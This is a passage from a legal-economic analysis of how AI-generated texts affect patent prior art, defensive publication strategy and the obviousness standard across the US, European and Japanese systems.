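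Under Japan's examination guidelines, examiners should cite an invention from a publication only if it is clear that a skilled person could have carried it out, given the publication and the common technical knowledge at the later applicant's filing date. American examiners can start by presuming that the skilled person could have done so.

How much detail the document needs depends on the field. In a 2012 case about an optical amplifier, the Intellectual Property High Court accepted a document that left parts of the design unclear, because skilled people at the time could have understood the rest. The same court has been stricter about new chemicals. In a 2008 case about a crystalline form of the antibiotic azithromycin, it observed that finding a way to make a new substance is often difficult, so a document may have to explain how. In 2010 it added that if the document does not explain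 this, skilled people must be able to find a method from common knowledge without trial and error or other creative effort.

The court's Grand Panel added a different condition in 2018, in a pyrimidine derivatives case concerning the cholesterol drug rosuvastatin. The challengers relied on a document containing a general chemical formula with more than 20 million possible variants. The panel held that prior art must be a concrete technical idea that a reader can extract from the document. When a formula covers an enormous number of options, a particular option qualifies only if the reader has a reason to choose it.

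On 13 February 2025 the High Court applied similar caution in a case about a drug for movement disorders. According to Nakayama, the court reasoned that an earlier document counts as disclosing a medical use only if a skilled person could recognise that the use was feasible. Otherwise, a speculative text could too easily defeat an invention that somebody had made to work. The same reasoning fits a language model's unsupported suggestion that a known compound might treat Parkinson's disease.

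### A million predicted compounds

Suppose that in May 2024 a university group posts a file of a million new molecules on a public archive that chemists can search by structure. A model has predicted that each molecule will block a certain enzyme. Every row contains a structure and a score, but no synthesis or laboratory data. In 2027 a drug company applies to patent the compound in row 417,203, which it has made and tested.

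If chemists could make the compound by joining two catalogue ingredients with a standard reaction, the company loses its claim to the compound in the United States. *Gleave* suggests that the length of the list is no defence. The EPO would reach the same result, because a chemist could supply the missing step from general knowledge. A Japanese examiner could probably cite the row too, reasoning that finding the route takes no creative effort. The pyrimidine decision leaves some doubt, because the file gives no particular reason to choose row 417,203, even though it names each compound individually rather than covering them all with a formula. The company could still seek protection for a new medical use or a particular formulation, but drug makers usually value a claim to the compound itself most.

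Now suppose the compound contains a ring system that nobody knew how to build, and the company spent two years working out a route. The three offices would begin their analyses differently.

| | United States | EPO | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemists know how to make it | The list defeats novelty | The list defeats novelty | The list probably defeats novelty |
| Nobody knows how to make it | The examiner presumes that chemists can make it until the company proves otherwise | The list does not count | The examiner should not cite the list for novelty |
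| Effect on obviousness if nobody can make it | The list can still count for what it teaches | None | Scholars disagree |

The American company should win in the end. Its records of two years' difficulty are good evidence that the list did not enable the compound. The list could still count towards obviousness, but in *In re Hoeksema* (1968) an American appeals court held that a compound is not obvious if there was no known or obvious way to make it. The company should therefore get a patent in all three places, but in the United States it has to pay to prove that the list was not enabling.

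That conclusion may not hold for later applicants. In the United States and Japan, the skilled person's knowledge at the later filing date can fill gaps in an older document. If chemists learn to build the difficult ring system in 2029, the 2024 list could defeat a claim filed in 2030 to another compound containing that ring system. As methods of planning syntheses improve, old lists that were useless as prior art will gradually become effective.

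The list also affects applications for compounds that are not on it. To reject a close relative of row 417,203 as obvious, an American examiner normally has to explain why a chemist would have started from that row. Its presence among a million untested predictions is a weak reason, particularly if the scores are unreliable. The argument would be much stronger if the file had marked its best twenty candidates and included laboratory results for them.

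### Whether a text that does not work can make an invention obvious

Japanese scholars largely agree that an unworkable text should not defeat the novelty of a workable invention, but they disagree about inventive step. The traditional view is that a document must pass the enablement test before an examiner may use it to assess either one. Tamura, a law professor who sits on the government's patent policy panel, thinks this requirement excludes useful information.

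A machine-written page might propose moulding a bottle cap's strap and disc together, from a rubber that would tear on first use. Under the traditional view, the page would not count as prior art. Tamura would count it and then ask how hard it was to make the idea work. The designer of a working cap would still get a patent if finding a tougher rubber took real ingenuity, but not if any packaging engineer would have switched to one. The Japan Patent Office's *産業構造審議会知的財産分科会 第54回特許制度小委員会 議事録*, the minutes of the panel's meeting on 4 June 2025, record Tamura explaining that the text would not destroy novelty either, because an invention that works is not the same as one that doesn't.

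Another panel member, Imamura, reached a similar result by suggesting that an examiner might start from the unworkable page and use another document to supply what was missing. Nakayama reports that Shoji, a former presiding judge of the Intellectual Property High Court, doubts that an unworkable text would give anyone a reason to combine it with the second document, and fears that admitting such texts would encourage hindsight. Examiners who have seen the finished cap may think the missing step was easier than it was.

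Maeda accepts much of Tamura's point in principle, since engineers do improve on published ideas that don't work yet. But the statute ties inventive step to the same "inventions" that count for novelty, so Maeda thinks at least the main document in an obviousness argument must meet the same standard. A fixed standard also makes decisions more predictable. As a practical compromise, Maeda suggests that examiners admit a document with slightly inadequate disclosure and consider its defects when they ask whether it would have motivated a skilled person.

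Nakayama is less committed to a single standard. Unworkable texts vary, and some of them probably teach a skilled reader something. One could read the statute's list of prior inventions as examples, so that other public information would also count towards inventive step. But it is hard to explain why the same document should be good enough for one test and not the other when the statute uses the same word for both.

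Tamura's argument about purpose is stronger. If a workable cap was an easy step from a public text, the public would probably have had it soon without a patent, even if the text contained a mistake. But Shoji's worry about hindsight is serious, and machine-written texts make the problem worse. With a billion pages to choose from, an examiner who already knows the invention can nearly always find one that comes close to it. Under Tamura's approach, examiners would therefore need to explain, using evidence other than the invention itself, why a skilled person would have taken that page seriously and how they would have corrected its mistakes.

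The disagreement may matter less for fluent falsehoods than for bare lists. Maeda points out that if a text looks workable and only an experiment could show that it is wrong, a Japanese examiner may be entitled to cite it, even though a court might later reject it. The Japanese applicant is then not much better off than an American one, because both have to find the error and prove it.

### Proposals to change the rules

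A patent office could refuse to count a machine-written text unless a qualified person had reviewed it. This would make it expensive to flood the public record with such texts. But an examiner can't tell from a web page whether anybody reviewed the text. The rule would also let someone patent a workable bottle cap that had been on a public website for years, because no engineer had approved the description. Human authors publish untested ideas too. American patents may contain "prophetic examples", which describe experiments that nobody has carried out, and there is no obvious reason to trust them more than a model's suggestions.

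Requiring labels on machine-written texts, an idea the USPTO asked about in one form in 2024, would be cheaper and could alert examiners to check enablement more closely. But a patent office has no authority over most people who post texts online, and the publishers most prone to producing misleading texts are the least likely to label them. Companies in the Japan Patent Office's study raised a similar objection to making applicants disclose their own use of AI. They said that their patent departments might not get accurate information from inventors and that nobody could be sure applicants were telling the truth.

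Shifting the burden of proof would address the problem more directly. For machine-written texts, American examiners could lose the presumption and have to show that a skilled person could carry out what the texts describe. The obvious objection, made in *Antor*, is that examiners have no laboratories. Someone would also have to prove that a machine wrote the text, and Yamanaka, who represented the Japan Intellectual Property Association on the panel, said that it would be harsh to make applicants do so.

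The shift could instead depend on what the document contains. An examiner who cites a chemical structure with no synthesis and no data would have to identify a plausible route, without needing to establish who or what produced the structure. Japanese examiners already have to do something close to this. The rule would take examiners time and do little about a detailed but false recipe. For bare lists, however, it seems the most workable of these reforms, because an examiner can see from the document whether the rule applies.

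Some chemical and drug companies in the Japanese study wanted to go further and exclude from the prior art any compound that merely appears in a database. This would protect a company that did the hard work of making one. It would also allow patents on compounds that the public effectively already had, because any competent chemist could quickly make them from the database entry.

Japan's panel has been moving towards clearer criteria that ignore authorship. The Japan Patent Office's *特許制度に関する検討課題について* (2025), the slides for the June meeting, proposed that the panel clarify what makes a document citable, such as whether a skilled person could make what it describes. The criteria would not include a check for AI use. Members who spoke on the issue broadly agreed. Kudo, of Osaka University, said that texts such as lists of chemicals nobody can manufacture could discourage real inventors. Imamura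 suggested worked examples for examiners, and several members wanted to avoid disturbing settled practice.

The office then commissioned the study published in March 2026, in which experts recommended that the guidelines explain the reasons for the enablement rule in more detail. At the time, Japan's guidelines still had nothing specific on AI-generated prior art. In June 2026, Nakayama wrote that the treatment of unworkable texts under inventive step was still unresolved.

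## Why a firm would publish an invention instead of patenting it

A *defensive publication* is a disclosure that a firm publishes so that nobody else can patent what it describes. The firm gives up exclusivity and keeps only the freedom to use its own invention. This can make sense if a patent would be worth less than it costs and secrecy is risky.

### Comparing the three choices

Suppose the maker of the bottle cap develops a cheaper way to mould the strap and disc as one piece. Rivals can't work out the process from the finished cap, so the firm could keep it secret. Let S be the extra profit from being the only firm that knows the process. Let q be the probability that a rival discovers and patents the same process, and L the firm's resulting loss from royalties, retooling or a halt in production. L can also include losses on later projects. According to IPWatchdog's *How Patent Races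 Impact Innovation* (2020), firms that lose a patent race do less follow-on work and have to invent around the winner's patent.

On average, secrecy is worth S − qL. Publishing costs d and gives the firm no advantage over its rivals, but it removes the risk, so it is worth −d. Publishing is therefore better than secrecy when

qL > S + d

IP.com's *Establish Prior Art in Minutes. Not Months*, a sales page for a publishing service, gives a price of as little as 2 per cent of the cost of a patent filing, which it says is tens of thousands of dollars. If a filing costs $30,000, d is $600. If L is $5 million and S is $300,000, the expected loss from a rival's patent is $100,000 when q is 2 per cent, so the firm should keep its secret. The expected loss rises to $1 million when q is 20 per cent, so the firm should publish. The break-even value of q is just over 6 per cent.

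A patent application that costs c, succeeds with probability p and would bring exclusivity worth V is worth pV − c on average. Process patents are often worth little, because infringement happens inside a rival's factory, where it is hard to detect. If V is $50,000, p is one half and c is $30,000, applying loses $5,000 on average, while publishing loses only $600. Applying would not keep the invention secret either, since patent offices normally publish applications after eighteen months. Lichtman, Baker and Kraus (2000), in *Strategic Disclosure in the Patent System*, add that an inventor may publish an invention because its commercial value is uncertain or because the office would probably reject the application.

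Publishing doesn't remove all the risk. A rival may already have filed, or the document may be too vague to enable the process. An examiner may also miss the document, and the firm then has to pay to challenge the patent. If a risk r remains after publication, publishing is better than secrecy only if (q − r)L > S + d. With q at 10 per cent and r at 5 per cent, publishing avoids an expected loss of only $250,000, so secrecy is better. A detailed document in a place that examiners search is therefore worth paying for.

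### How AI changes the calculation

Language models reduce d, the cost of publishing. *Technical Disclosure Common*, an entry in the CORE index of research papers, describes a defensive publication that its author produced with the help of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. The saving hardly matters for the moulding process, because cutting d from $600 to nothing lowers the break-even value of q only from 6.01 to 6.00 per cent. It matters much more for minor ideas. If S is $100, L is $50,000 and q is 1 per cent, the expected loss is $500, so the firm should do nothing when d is $600 but publish when d is $50. Cheaper drafting will therefore mostly add publications about small improvements.

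The effect on q could be much larger. If ten rivals each have a 0.2 per cent chance of patenting the process, and their chances are independent, q is 2 per cent. If AI raises each rival's chance to 2.2 per cent, q is 20 per cent, and the firm should switch from secrecy to publication. A firm that found its process by asking a widely available model has particular reason to worry, because its rivals can ask the same model. One electronics or telecoms company in the Japan Patent Office's study feared that well-funded foreign AI developers might obtain enormous numbers of patents if inventions made autonomously by AI became patentable. However, every machine-written text that blocks a rival's patent lowers q.

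AI may make patents cheaper to draft, but many companies in the same study expected patents to become harder to get as machine-written prior art accumulates. For a valuable invention, the lower chance of getting a patent is likely to matter more than the savings on drafting. If V is $1 million, a fall in p from 60 to 50 per cent reduces the applicant's expected return by $100,000, more than three times the assumed cost of the whole application.

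### Publishing to stop a rival's patent

Besides protecting an invention it already uses, a firm might publish incomplete research to stop a competitor from getting a patent. Parchomovsky (2000), in *Publish or Perish*, gives the example of two chip makers. One has a design 10 per cent faster than the best existing chip, which is enough for a patent, while the other's is only 5 per cent faster, which isn't. The second firm can make the first one's improvement look too small to patent by publishing its own design.

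Parchomovsky models such a race as a dice game between two drug companies. Each can pay for two rolls of a die that has a 1 on three faces and a 4 on the other three. A patent requires an advance of at least 6 steps over the prior art, so a company needs two 4s. The patent holder earns $20 and its rival nothing, but if nobody gets a patent, they share the market and earn $8 each. Suppose one company has 8 steps and the other has 5. If the second publishes, the first is only 3 steps ahead of the prior art and gets no patent. A company with 2 steps can't block the patent this way, because its rival would still be 6 steps ahead. If both companies always rolled twice, publication would prevent four of every seven patents. Parchomovsky concedes that real obviousness decisions are not this arithmetical. A vague publication also might not block a patent.

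A trailing firm may win a cheap licence from the leader just by threatening to publish. Parchomovsky doubted that such deals would be common, since a leader who paid one rival would attract threats from others and could not easily tell which were real. Lichtman and colleagues were less doubtful, because the trailing firm can show the leader its draft article and publish it as planned if the talks fail.

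*The Promise and Perils of Strategic Publication to Create Prior Art* (Eisenberg, 2000) responds to Parchomovsky, and Lichtman and colleagues cite it for how the prior-art rules apply to trailing firms. Their own analysis identifies two limits on the tactic. First, American law then favoured the first inventor, so a leader who had already conceived the complete invention was largely safe from later publications if it filed within a year of them. Second, a trailing firm that publishes before the leader has completed the invention may still have a chance of winning the patent itself, and its publication may destroy that chance.

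The timing limit became much weaker in March 2013, when the United States began giving priority to the first inventor to file. A rival's publication can now count as prior art if it appears before the leader files, unless the leader had already published the same thing within the year before filing. Parchomovsky had predicted that this kind of rule would favour firms that publish.

Valentine, Zhang and Zheng tested the prediction in *Strategic Scientific Disclosure* (2024), using listed American firms from 2008 to 2015. They classed a firm as lagging in a technology if the share of its patents in that technology was in the bottom quarter among competitors. IBM, for example, lagged in aircraft, which made up 0.004 per cent of its patents, compared with 9.4 per cent of Boeing's. After the reform, firms published more scientific papers in the fields where they lagged, compared with their other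 fields and with firms that were not behind. The increase was larger among firms short of money and among those that had relied less on foreign patents, for which the American reform was a bigger change.

Competitors of the lagging firms also received more rejections for lack of novelty and for obviousness. This is weaker evidence that the tactic works, because a rush to file earlier would also create more prior art. The rise in papers has an innocent explanation too, since a firm that no longer expects to win a patent has less reason to keep its research secret.

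Leading firms may publish as well. Lichtman and colleagues argue that a leader can persuade rivals to give up by publishing, because publication reduces the value of the eventual patent or reveals how far ahead the leader is. Baker and Mezzetti (2005), in *Disclosure as a Strategy in the Patent Race*, show that publication can also prolong a race. It raises the standard an invention must meet to earn a patent, which gives the publisher more time to produce a patentable invention of its own.

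### What IBM and Xerox did

IBM's Technical Disclosure Bulletin, the best-documented publishing programme, had little to do with patent races. IBM started it in 1958, two years after settling an antitrust case by agreeing to license its existing and future patents to anyone who applied. Bhaskarabhatla and Pennings (2012), in *Defensive Disclosure under Antitrust Enforcement*, counted 119 defensive disclosures in the bulletin's first year and 378 inventions for which IBM filed patent applications. By 1967 IBM was publishing 72 per cent of the inventions its researchers reported. Disclosures peaked at 4,229 in 1990, when IBM patented only one invention in five.

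In terms of the model, antitrust action reduced V. IBM had limited ability to exclude competitors, and more patents could have attracted more trouble. Bhaskarabhatla and Pennings suppose that the risk of antitrust action is zP, where P is the share of inventions that the firm patents. If a patented invention earns M, a published one earns D and the expected penalty is C, the most profitable share to patent is

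P = (M − D) / [2z(M − D + C)]

If z is 1 and there is no penalty, the firm should patent half its inventions. If the penalty equals the gain from exclusivity, M − D, it should patent a quarter.

The timing fits this account. The government filed another antitrust case in 1969, and disclosures by IBM's semiconductor inventors rose from 54 that year to 201 in 1970. But the programme kept growing after the American case ended in 1982. A European case explains part of this later growth, and IBM's internal rewards probably explain some of the rest. Researchers earned three career points for a patent, one for a defensive disclosure and none for a scientific paper. Former research directors recalled that many researchers preferred disclosures because patents took so long.

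IBM did not publish only its weaker inventions. The 9.5 per cent of inventors with at least one very highly cited patent wrote 21.5 per cent of the disclosures. Bhaskarabhatla, Deng and Liu (2024), in *Open disclosure using invention pledges*, found that IBM's own patents cited its disclosures about two years before other firms' patents did. This suggests that publishing gave IBM a head start on improvements, besides freedom to operate. The result covers only cited disclosures.

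The programme cost IBM a lot of income. The company began to patent more and publish less in the 1990s, and its licensing revenue rose from $30 million in 1992 to $1.5 billion by 2000. Xerox also shifted from publishing to patenting. It agreed to license its patents cheaply in a 1975 antitrust settlement and published 456 inventions defensively the following year, about as many as it patented. In 2000 it published 21 and filed for 1,028 patents.

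### Where firms publish now

The journal Research Disclosure has carried defensive publications since the 1960s. Ganglmair and Kann (2025), in *Looking for Innovation Beyond the Patent System*, count 50,778 up to 2022, an average of about 830 a year. Annual numbers were highest between 1997 and 2004 and then returned to their earlier level. International search rules have required patent offices to check the journal since 2001. Authors can publish anonymously, so they can block patents without revealing to competitors who is working on what.

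Ganglmair and Kann used a language model to compare the journal's texts with patents. In the early 1990s, more than 60 per cent of the physics disclosures appeared before the three most similar patents were filed. Similar wording doesn't prove that the disclosures described the same inventions, but the result suggests they were not simply leftovers. Ganglmair and Kann also cite Henkel and Lernbecher, who conducted 56 interviews with German industrial firms and found that seven out of ten companies used defensive publication, for up to a third of their inventions.

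IP.com, whose price is given above, offers time-stamped publication within minutes and promises to block competitors from patenting the same concept anywhere in the world. That promise is too strong, because a publication cannot defeat an application that a competitor has already filed, and it may not disclose enough to block a patent on a specific version of the concept.

Technical Disclosure Commons is a free website that Google supports. Laura Sheridan, Google's head of patent policy, said in an interview that such a site needs to establish a date and make documents accessible. beSpacific's *This Tiny Website Is Google’s First Line of Defense in the Patent Wars*, which quoted the interview, also reported that Technical Disclosure Commons had struggled to compete with better-established archives.

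Technical Disclosure Commons' *Content Posted in 2026* (2026) lists 180 items between the letter Q and titles beginning "Sen", so the total for the year is probably well over a thousand. HP contributed a method for calibrating printer nozzles, an anonymous author disclosed a salt of the migraine drug rimegepant, and one man posted three versions of a tent peg. Several papers claim to solve major puzzles in cosmology. An examiner can search all of this, but nothing marks which disclosures are useful. At the 1.3 cents a text estimated earlier, a language model could produce 4,229 disclosures, the number from IBM's peak year, for about $55, so outlets without review or fees could fill up quickly.

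### The right to keep using a secret invention

In many countries, a firm that was already using an invention may keep using it after somebody else patents it. This *prior-user right* reduces the potential loss, L, which makes secrecy safer. If it cut the moulding firm's potential loss from $5 million to $1 million, the expected loss at a q of 20 per cent would be $200,000. That is less than the $300,000 value of the secret, so the firm should no longer publish.

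Limits on the right keep L above zero. In the United States, section 273 of the patent statute generally requires commercial use at least a year before the patent's effective filing date, and the user must prove it by clear and convincing evidence. The Japan Patent Office's study found no American case in which the right was a main issue. German law mostly confines the user to what it was doing at the filing date, though it allows some obvious variations. There is no Europe-wide right, so a firm that relied on its use in Germany could still have to stop production in France.

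Japan also protects firms that have only prepared to use an invention, but neither country protects an untested idea in a company's files. Automated research is likely to leave firms with many such ideas, and publishing them may be the only cheap way to keep them available.

It is unclear whether a firm could claim a prior user right for an invention that an AI system made autonomously. The Japanese study found no statute, guideline or case on the point in any of the six jurisdictions it checked. Most of the eleven companies interviewed thought the firm should have the right, because the right is meant to protect people who use inventions or prepare to use them, not people who make them. None of the five legal experts objected in principle.

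The difficulty in Japan is the wording of Article 79, which covers someone who made the invention independently or learned of it from the person who did. Some of the experts thought this would be hard to apply when no person made the invention, and suggested the legislature might have to amend the article. Section 273 should be less of a problem, because it requires commercial use in good faith and does not require the user to have invented anything.

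Proving the facts could be harder than interpreting the law. A firm might have to show that its AI system produced the invention before the rival filed and without drawing on the rival's work, so the experts suggested that it may need to preserve the system and its data. Some companies worried instead that competitors would defeat good patents by falsely claiming that their AI had been using the invention all along. Dated records of prompts, outputs and factory use would help courts to distinguish these cases, but keeping them would add to the burden of secrecy. A firm that publishes needs to prove only what the document contained and when it became public.

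## Whether the skilled person should be assumed to use AI

AI adds to the prior art and may also change what an ordinary worker can do with it. If an ordinary chemist has software that reads the literature, proposes combinations and predicts the results, work that once took insight may become routine, and therefore obvious, even if the statute does not change.

### How courts and patent offices set the level

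The factors for setting the level of ordinary skill under *Graham* come from cases including *In re GPAC* (1995), and one or two of them may dominate. The result is usually a short description of a worker. *Flash of Inspiration* (Perritt, 2026) quotes one from *Redline Detection v. Star Envirotech* (2015), a case about diagnostic equipment for cars. The expert witness described a person with a high-school diploma and seven to ten years' experience, or more schooling and less experience. In *Ex parte Hiyamizu* (1988), the patent office's appeal board rejected a definition that called for a doctorate-level engineer or scientist working at least 40 hours a week in semiconductor research.

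Often nobody writes a description of the skilled person. In *Okajima v. Bourdeau* (2001), the Federal Circuit allowed this when the cited documents show the level of skill. Published papers would therefore be a natural place to look for evidence that a field uses AI.

Courts have also changed their view of how inventive the skilled person is. In *Standard Oil v. American Cyanamid* (1985), the Federal Circuit described someone who follows conventional wisdom and does not set out to innovate, whether through expensive systematic research or extraordinary insight. The Supreme Court assumed more inventiveness in *KSR*, where it said that the skilled person has ordinary creativity and can often fit several patents together like pieces of a puzzle.

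*KSR* also revived the argument that an invention was "obvious to try". When there is a design need or market pressure to solve a problem, and a finite number of identified, predictable solutions, a skilled person has good reason to try the known options. If one of them succeeds as expected, it is probably a product of ordinary skill. The skilled person must have had a *reasonable expectation of success*, which is more than hope but less than certainty.

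The European Patent Office's guidelines presume a practitioner of average knowledge and ability who has access to all the prior art and the means and capacity for routine work and experiments normal in the field. Examiners ask whether this person *would* have arrived at the invention, not just whether they could have. According to Shoji, the former presiding judge, Japan's guidelines list four attributes: common technical knowledge at the filing date, the ability to use ordinary technical means for research, ordinary creativity in matters such as choosing materials, and command of all the prior art in the field and of technology related to the problem. The person may be a team of specialists.

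European and Japanese examiners can therefore ask whether AI is normal research equipment. American examiners have no equivalent phrase, but they could consider AI under two of the *GPAC* factors, the sophistication of the technology and the pace of innovation.

American courts have raised the level of skill they expect of the skilled person before. Perritt summarises the legal scholar Jonathan Darrow's distinction between people who can build a bicycle, design one, or invent new bicycle technology. The courts began in 1850 with the ordinary mechanic, who can build. *KSR* refers repeatedly to a designer, and some recent opinions come close to describing a researcher. Darrow would abandon the researcher's perspective because it weakens the incentive to invent. Assuming that the skilled person uses AI would move the standard further toward that perspective.

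### The argument for a higher bar

The case for assuming AI use has four steps:

1. Ordinary skill includes using the tools that people in the field ordinarily use.
2. People in the field ordinarily use AI.
3. AI widens the range of documents they can understand, combinations they can try and results they can predict.
4. More inventions are therefore obvious to them.

The principle about tools is hard to dispute. It would be strange to grant a patent on a hinge in 2026 just because the calculations behind it would have been difficult with a slide rule. Nakayama adds that nobody needs the promise of a patent to produce an invention that skilled people would easily reach with AI.

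Perritt identifies several ways AI widens what a skilled person can do. It finds documents by concept, even if the searcher uses the wrong keywords. It explains papers written in another field's jargon and reveals connections between fields. It can also suggest a reason to combine two documents.

Better searching within the inventor's own field should make no legal difference, because the skilled person is already presumed to know all the relevant prior art there. The gains that matter are in understanding and using that art. Fifty documents contain 1,225 possible pairs, and 5,000 documents contain about 12.5 million. A human reader will never consider most of those 12.5 million pairs, but software might pick out the few dozen promising ones.

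It is less clear whether AI should also bring in documents from other fields. Perritt thinks the limit to analogous art may matter less, since it reflected the specialisation of human workers. The Intellectual Property Owners Association (IPO) defended the limit in its *Comments regarding the impact of the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2024), a response to the USPTO's fifteen questions. It argued that a tool that makes a remote document easier to find does not give anyone a reason to look for it. This seems right for a document that has nothing to do with the problem. But if packaging engineers routinely describe a leak to a model and ask how other industries stop leaks, they might reasonably find a heart-valve paper.

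### From a person with a tool to the tool itself

Ryan Abbott, a law professor, took the argument furthest in *Everything Is Obvious* (2019). In Abbott's account, people at first invent with some help from machines, and the skilled person should be assumed to have the same help. Once "inventive machines" become the standard means of research in a field, the machine should replace the person as the benchmark for obviousness. That benchmark rises as machines improve from specialised systems to general ones. In the final stage, everything is obvious to commonly used computers. As Perritt reports, Abbott concluded that no more patents should then be granted unless the criteria changed radically, but that patents might also be unnecessary, because ordinary workers with machines could invent whatever was needed.

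One can accept that the skilled person uses AI and still reject a standard that replaces the person with a machine. A person using a tool still chooses the problem and decides which results to pursue, and the statute refers to a "person". Kenny Truong, another writer Perritt cites, took this position in 2024. AUTM (2024), an association for people who license university inventions, also told the USPTO that the skilled person must be human. Perritt disagrees, arguing that the skilled person has always been a composite fiction.

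Perritt nevertheless expects some inventions to meet even a machine standard. The article contrasts Thomas Edison, whose staff tried one alternative after another, with Nikola Tesla, who said the idea for an alternating-current motor came to him in a sudden vision in a Budapest park in 1882. Perritt thinks AI can imitate Edison but not Tesla, because language models learn from what people have already written, and a genuine insight has not been written down.

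This argument would imply that AI cannot invent at all, because no new invention has been written down before somebody makes it. Yet Perritt starts from the worry that AI may soon invent nearly everything. How one inventor found a solution also doesn't show whether other people could have found it. A chemist might get the idea for a catalyst from a dream, even though a routine screen would have found the same catalyst a week later.

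The Supreme Court tried something similar in *Cuno v. Automatic Devices* (1941), when it required a "flash of creative genius". Congress provided in the 1952 Patent Act that how an invention was made does not count against its patentability, and in *Graham* the Court read this as rejecting the flash test. Perritt accepts that the law cannot require insight, and presents insight as a reason why some inventions will be hard to trace from the prior art. That may be true, but it leaves an examiner with only the prior art to check.

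The 1952 rule also protects inventors who use AI. As AUTM points out, using it must not in itself make an invention unpatentable. But the rule is about how the inventor worked, while the higher-bar argument is about what others in the field could have done. So an invention made without AI may be obvious because a public model would have led others to it, while one made with a private model may be non-obvious.

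### Whether people in the field really use it

Perritt argues that the USPTO should take official notice that the leading AI tools are available to skilled people, because it would be unusual for anybody in any field to make no use of generative AI. This test is too loose, since a chemist may use a chatbot to draft emails without using it to choose catalysts. The test should be whether people in the field used AI for the kind of problem that the invention solved.

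IPO and AUTM both wanted the office to decide from evidence in each case, but they proposed different tests. IPO wanted the office to consider whether an AI tool was accessible and frequently used in the relevant field when the applicant filed. It doubted that one broad rule would work, because AI is more advanced in some industries than in others. AUTM wanted the office to consider whether a skilled person could find and access the tool, and what had been published about how to use it in the field. It suggested that the office keep an index where makers of public tools could choose to list them.

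Suppose somebody posts a good program for designing valves, and three people download it. The skilled person would probably know about the program under AUTM's test, but it would fail IPO's test because it is not in common use. IPO's test is closer to the idea of *ordinary* skill. AUTM's test also seems inconsistent with its warning, in the same letter, against creating a "superhuman PHOSITA".

Both groups represent patent owners. IPO's board includes people from Google, IBM and Pfizer, and AUTM's members license inventions for universities. They have an interest in keeping the bar for patentability low, yet both accept, at least in principle, that AI tools can count towards ordinary skill. They disagree with Perritt mainly about when AI tools should count and what proof is needed.

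In Japan, Nakayama considers two ways to decide whether AI is an "ordinary technical means". An office could measure the share of people in the field who use it, or ask whether it is reasonable to expect a skilled person to use it. Nakayama thinks that Japanese practice is closer to the second and that AI already qualifies in many fields.

The evidence for this comes from the Japan Patent Office's examination handbook. One of its examples is a device that estimates cancer risk from blood markers as a doctor would, and another is a system that adjusts a laser cutter as its operator would. The handbook treats both as obvious, and neither example includes figures on how many people use AI. The Intellectual Property High Court reasoned similarly in 2022 about a system that counted the nuclei in images of egg cells to judge whether they had been fertilised. Machine learning was already well known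 in reproductive medicine for this kind of image analysis.

These examples support a narrower conclusion than Nakayama draws. In each one, AI is part of the claimed product, and the obvious step is to automate a job that people already did. The examples do not show that a chemist looking for a new compound would have used AI to find it. Japanese filing statistics have the same limitation. Nakayama cites 9,048 applications in 2023 for inventions that apply AI to some task, out of roughly 300,000 in total. The figure shows that AI appears in products across many fields, but not how many of the other applicants used it in their research.

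Large and small firms may also differ in their use of AI. A specialist firm with eight employees may have no AI tools while its biggest competitor uses them every day. The law has never adjusted the skilled person to the applicant's means, so a small firm cannot rely on its lack of AI tools, just as it cannot rely on not having read the literature. But if only two or three very large firms use a tool, it is not yet ordinary in the field. Shoji raises the related problem of systems available only inside one company. An examiner can't easily learn what such a system does, and most people in the field could not have used it.

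### What the tool could do on the filing date

Examiners must judge obviousness as of the effective filing date, but AI tools change quickly. IPO proposed requiring that the model was available to the skilled person before that date, and that its training data and any sources it used to produce an answer also predate it. Otherwise, its answer may draw on the invention itself or on work that built on it.

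Developers rarely publish a full list of training data, so a challenger could seldom prove this for a commercial model. The condition is sensible if someone relies on a particular answer. It may be too strict if the question is only whether people in the field could do a certain task, since papers from the time could show how well the tool worked.

AUTM also asked whether the examiner should assume that the skilled person would have retrained a public model on newer data. For example, the model might date from June 2024, a useful set of measurements might appear in January 2025, and the inventor might file in March. AUTM initially thought the answer depends on common practice in the field.

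Dates also affect the value of objective evidence. If good engineers failed to solve a problem for twenty years, that normally suggests the solution was not obvious. The evidence is weaker if a powerful tool came into common use in year twenty and the solution followed six months later, because the earlier failures show only that the problem was hard without the tool.

Shoji doubts that examiners could reconstruct the standard AI of a past date. A patent office can't realistically preserve every version of every common model. If it simply told applicants that the AI of the time made their inventions obvious, they would have little reason to accept the decision and no clear way to answer it.

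### Finding candidates and predicting success

A tool can produce good suggestions without letting anyone predict which will work. AUTM therefore distinguished validated from unvalidated tools. If a tool performs at least as well as the field's accepted real-world test, its prediction might give a skilled person a reasonable expectation of success. An unvalidated tool may suggest useful ideas, but AUTM would not let it change what counts as predictable.

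The distinction matters most in what patent lawyers call the unpredictable arts, chiefly chemistry and biology, where small changes can have large effects. Maeda discusses *materials informatics*, the use of software to predict the properties of new materials. Maeda describes its predictions as not yet very accurate, but expects that if they improved dramatically, inventions based on them would often lack an inventive step, because other skilled people could obtain the same predictions. (The same improvement could also reduce the experimental data that applicants must disclose.)

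According to Maeda, most opinions in a Japanese study published in March 2025 were that no such improvement would occur. That forecast is a poor basis for a lasting rule. A model's accuracy can vary between properties as well as over time. It might predict a material's density well but its resistance to corrosion badly, so an examiner needs evidence of how accurately it predicts the property that matters to the claim.

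AI also makes hindsight easier. Perritt notes that one can ask a model why anybody would combine two documents. An examiner who has read the application knows which two to ask about, whereas the skilled person had to find them among thousands. Shoji quotes a 2009 decision of the Intellectual Property High Court that addresses the same danger. The court required some suggestion that a skilled person would have done what led to the invention, not just that they could have tried it. AI increases the number of things people could try, but that does not show they would have tried any particular one.

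Shoji fears that rejections would rise sharply if anything a standard model could produce counted as obvious. Nakayama would address this by requiring examiners to point to actual uses of AI in the applicant's field, rather than to what AI can do in general. Combined with the points about dates and accuracy, this suggests a workable standard in which the examiner would name a tool, show that people in the field used it on similar problems before the filing date, and give evidence of how often its predictions proved correct.

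### Recent decisions and guidelines

The Federal Circuit decided *The Nielsen Company (US), LLC v. TVision Insights, Inc.* (2026) on 14 August 2026. IPWatchdog's *Federal Circuit Upholds PTAB Obviousness Finding Against Nielsen Audience Measurement Patent* (2026) describes the decision as precedential. The patent covered a camera system that identifies who is watching television. The challenger relied on a scientific paper about recognising facial expressions in low-resolution images, and Nielsen replied that the paper was not analogous art. Nielsen said its inventor's problem was that lamps came on too often, which wasted power, produced heat and annoyed viewers.

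Judge Dyk, writing for the court, held that a patent may address problems it does not name. The paper was relevant because the claims at issue did not mention a lamp and the patent was also about detecting and analysing faces. The judge quoted an earlier test based on where a skilled person would reasonably look and what they would reasonably search for.

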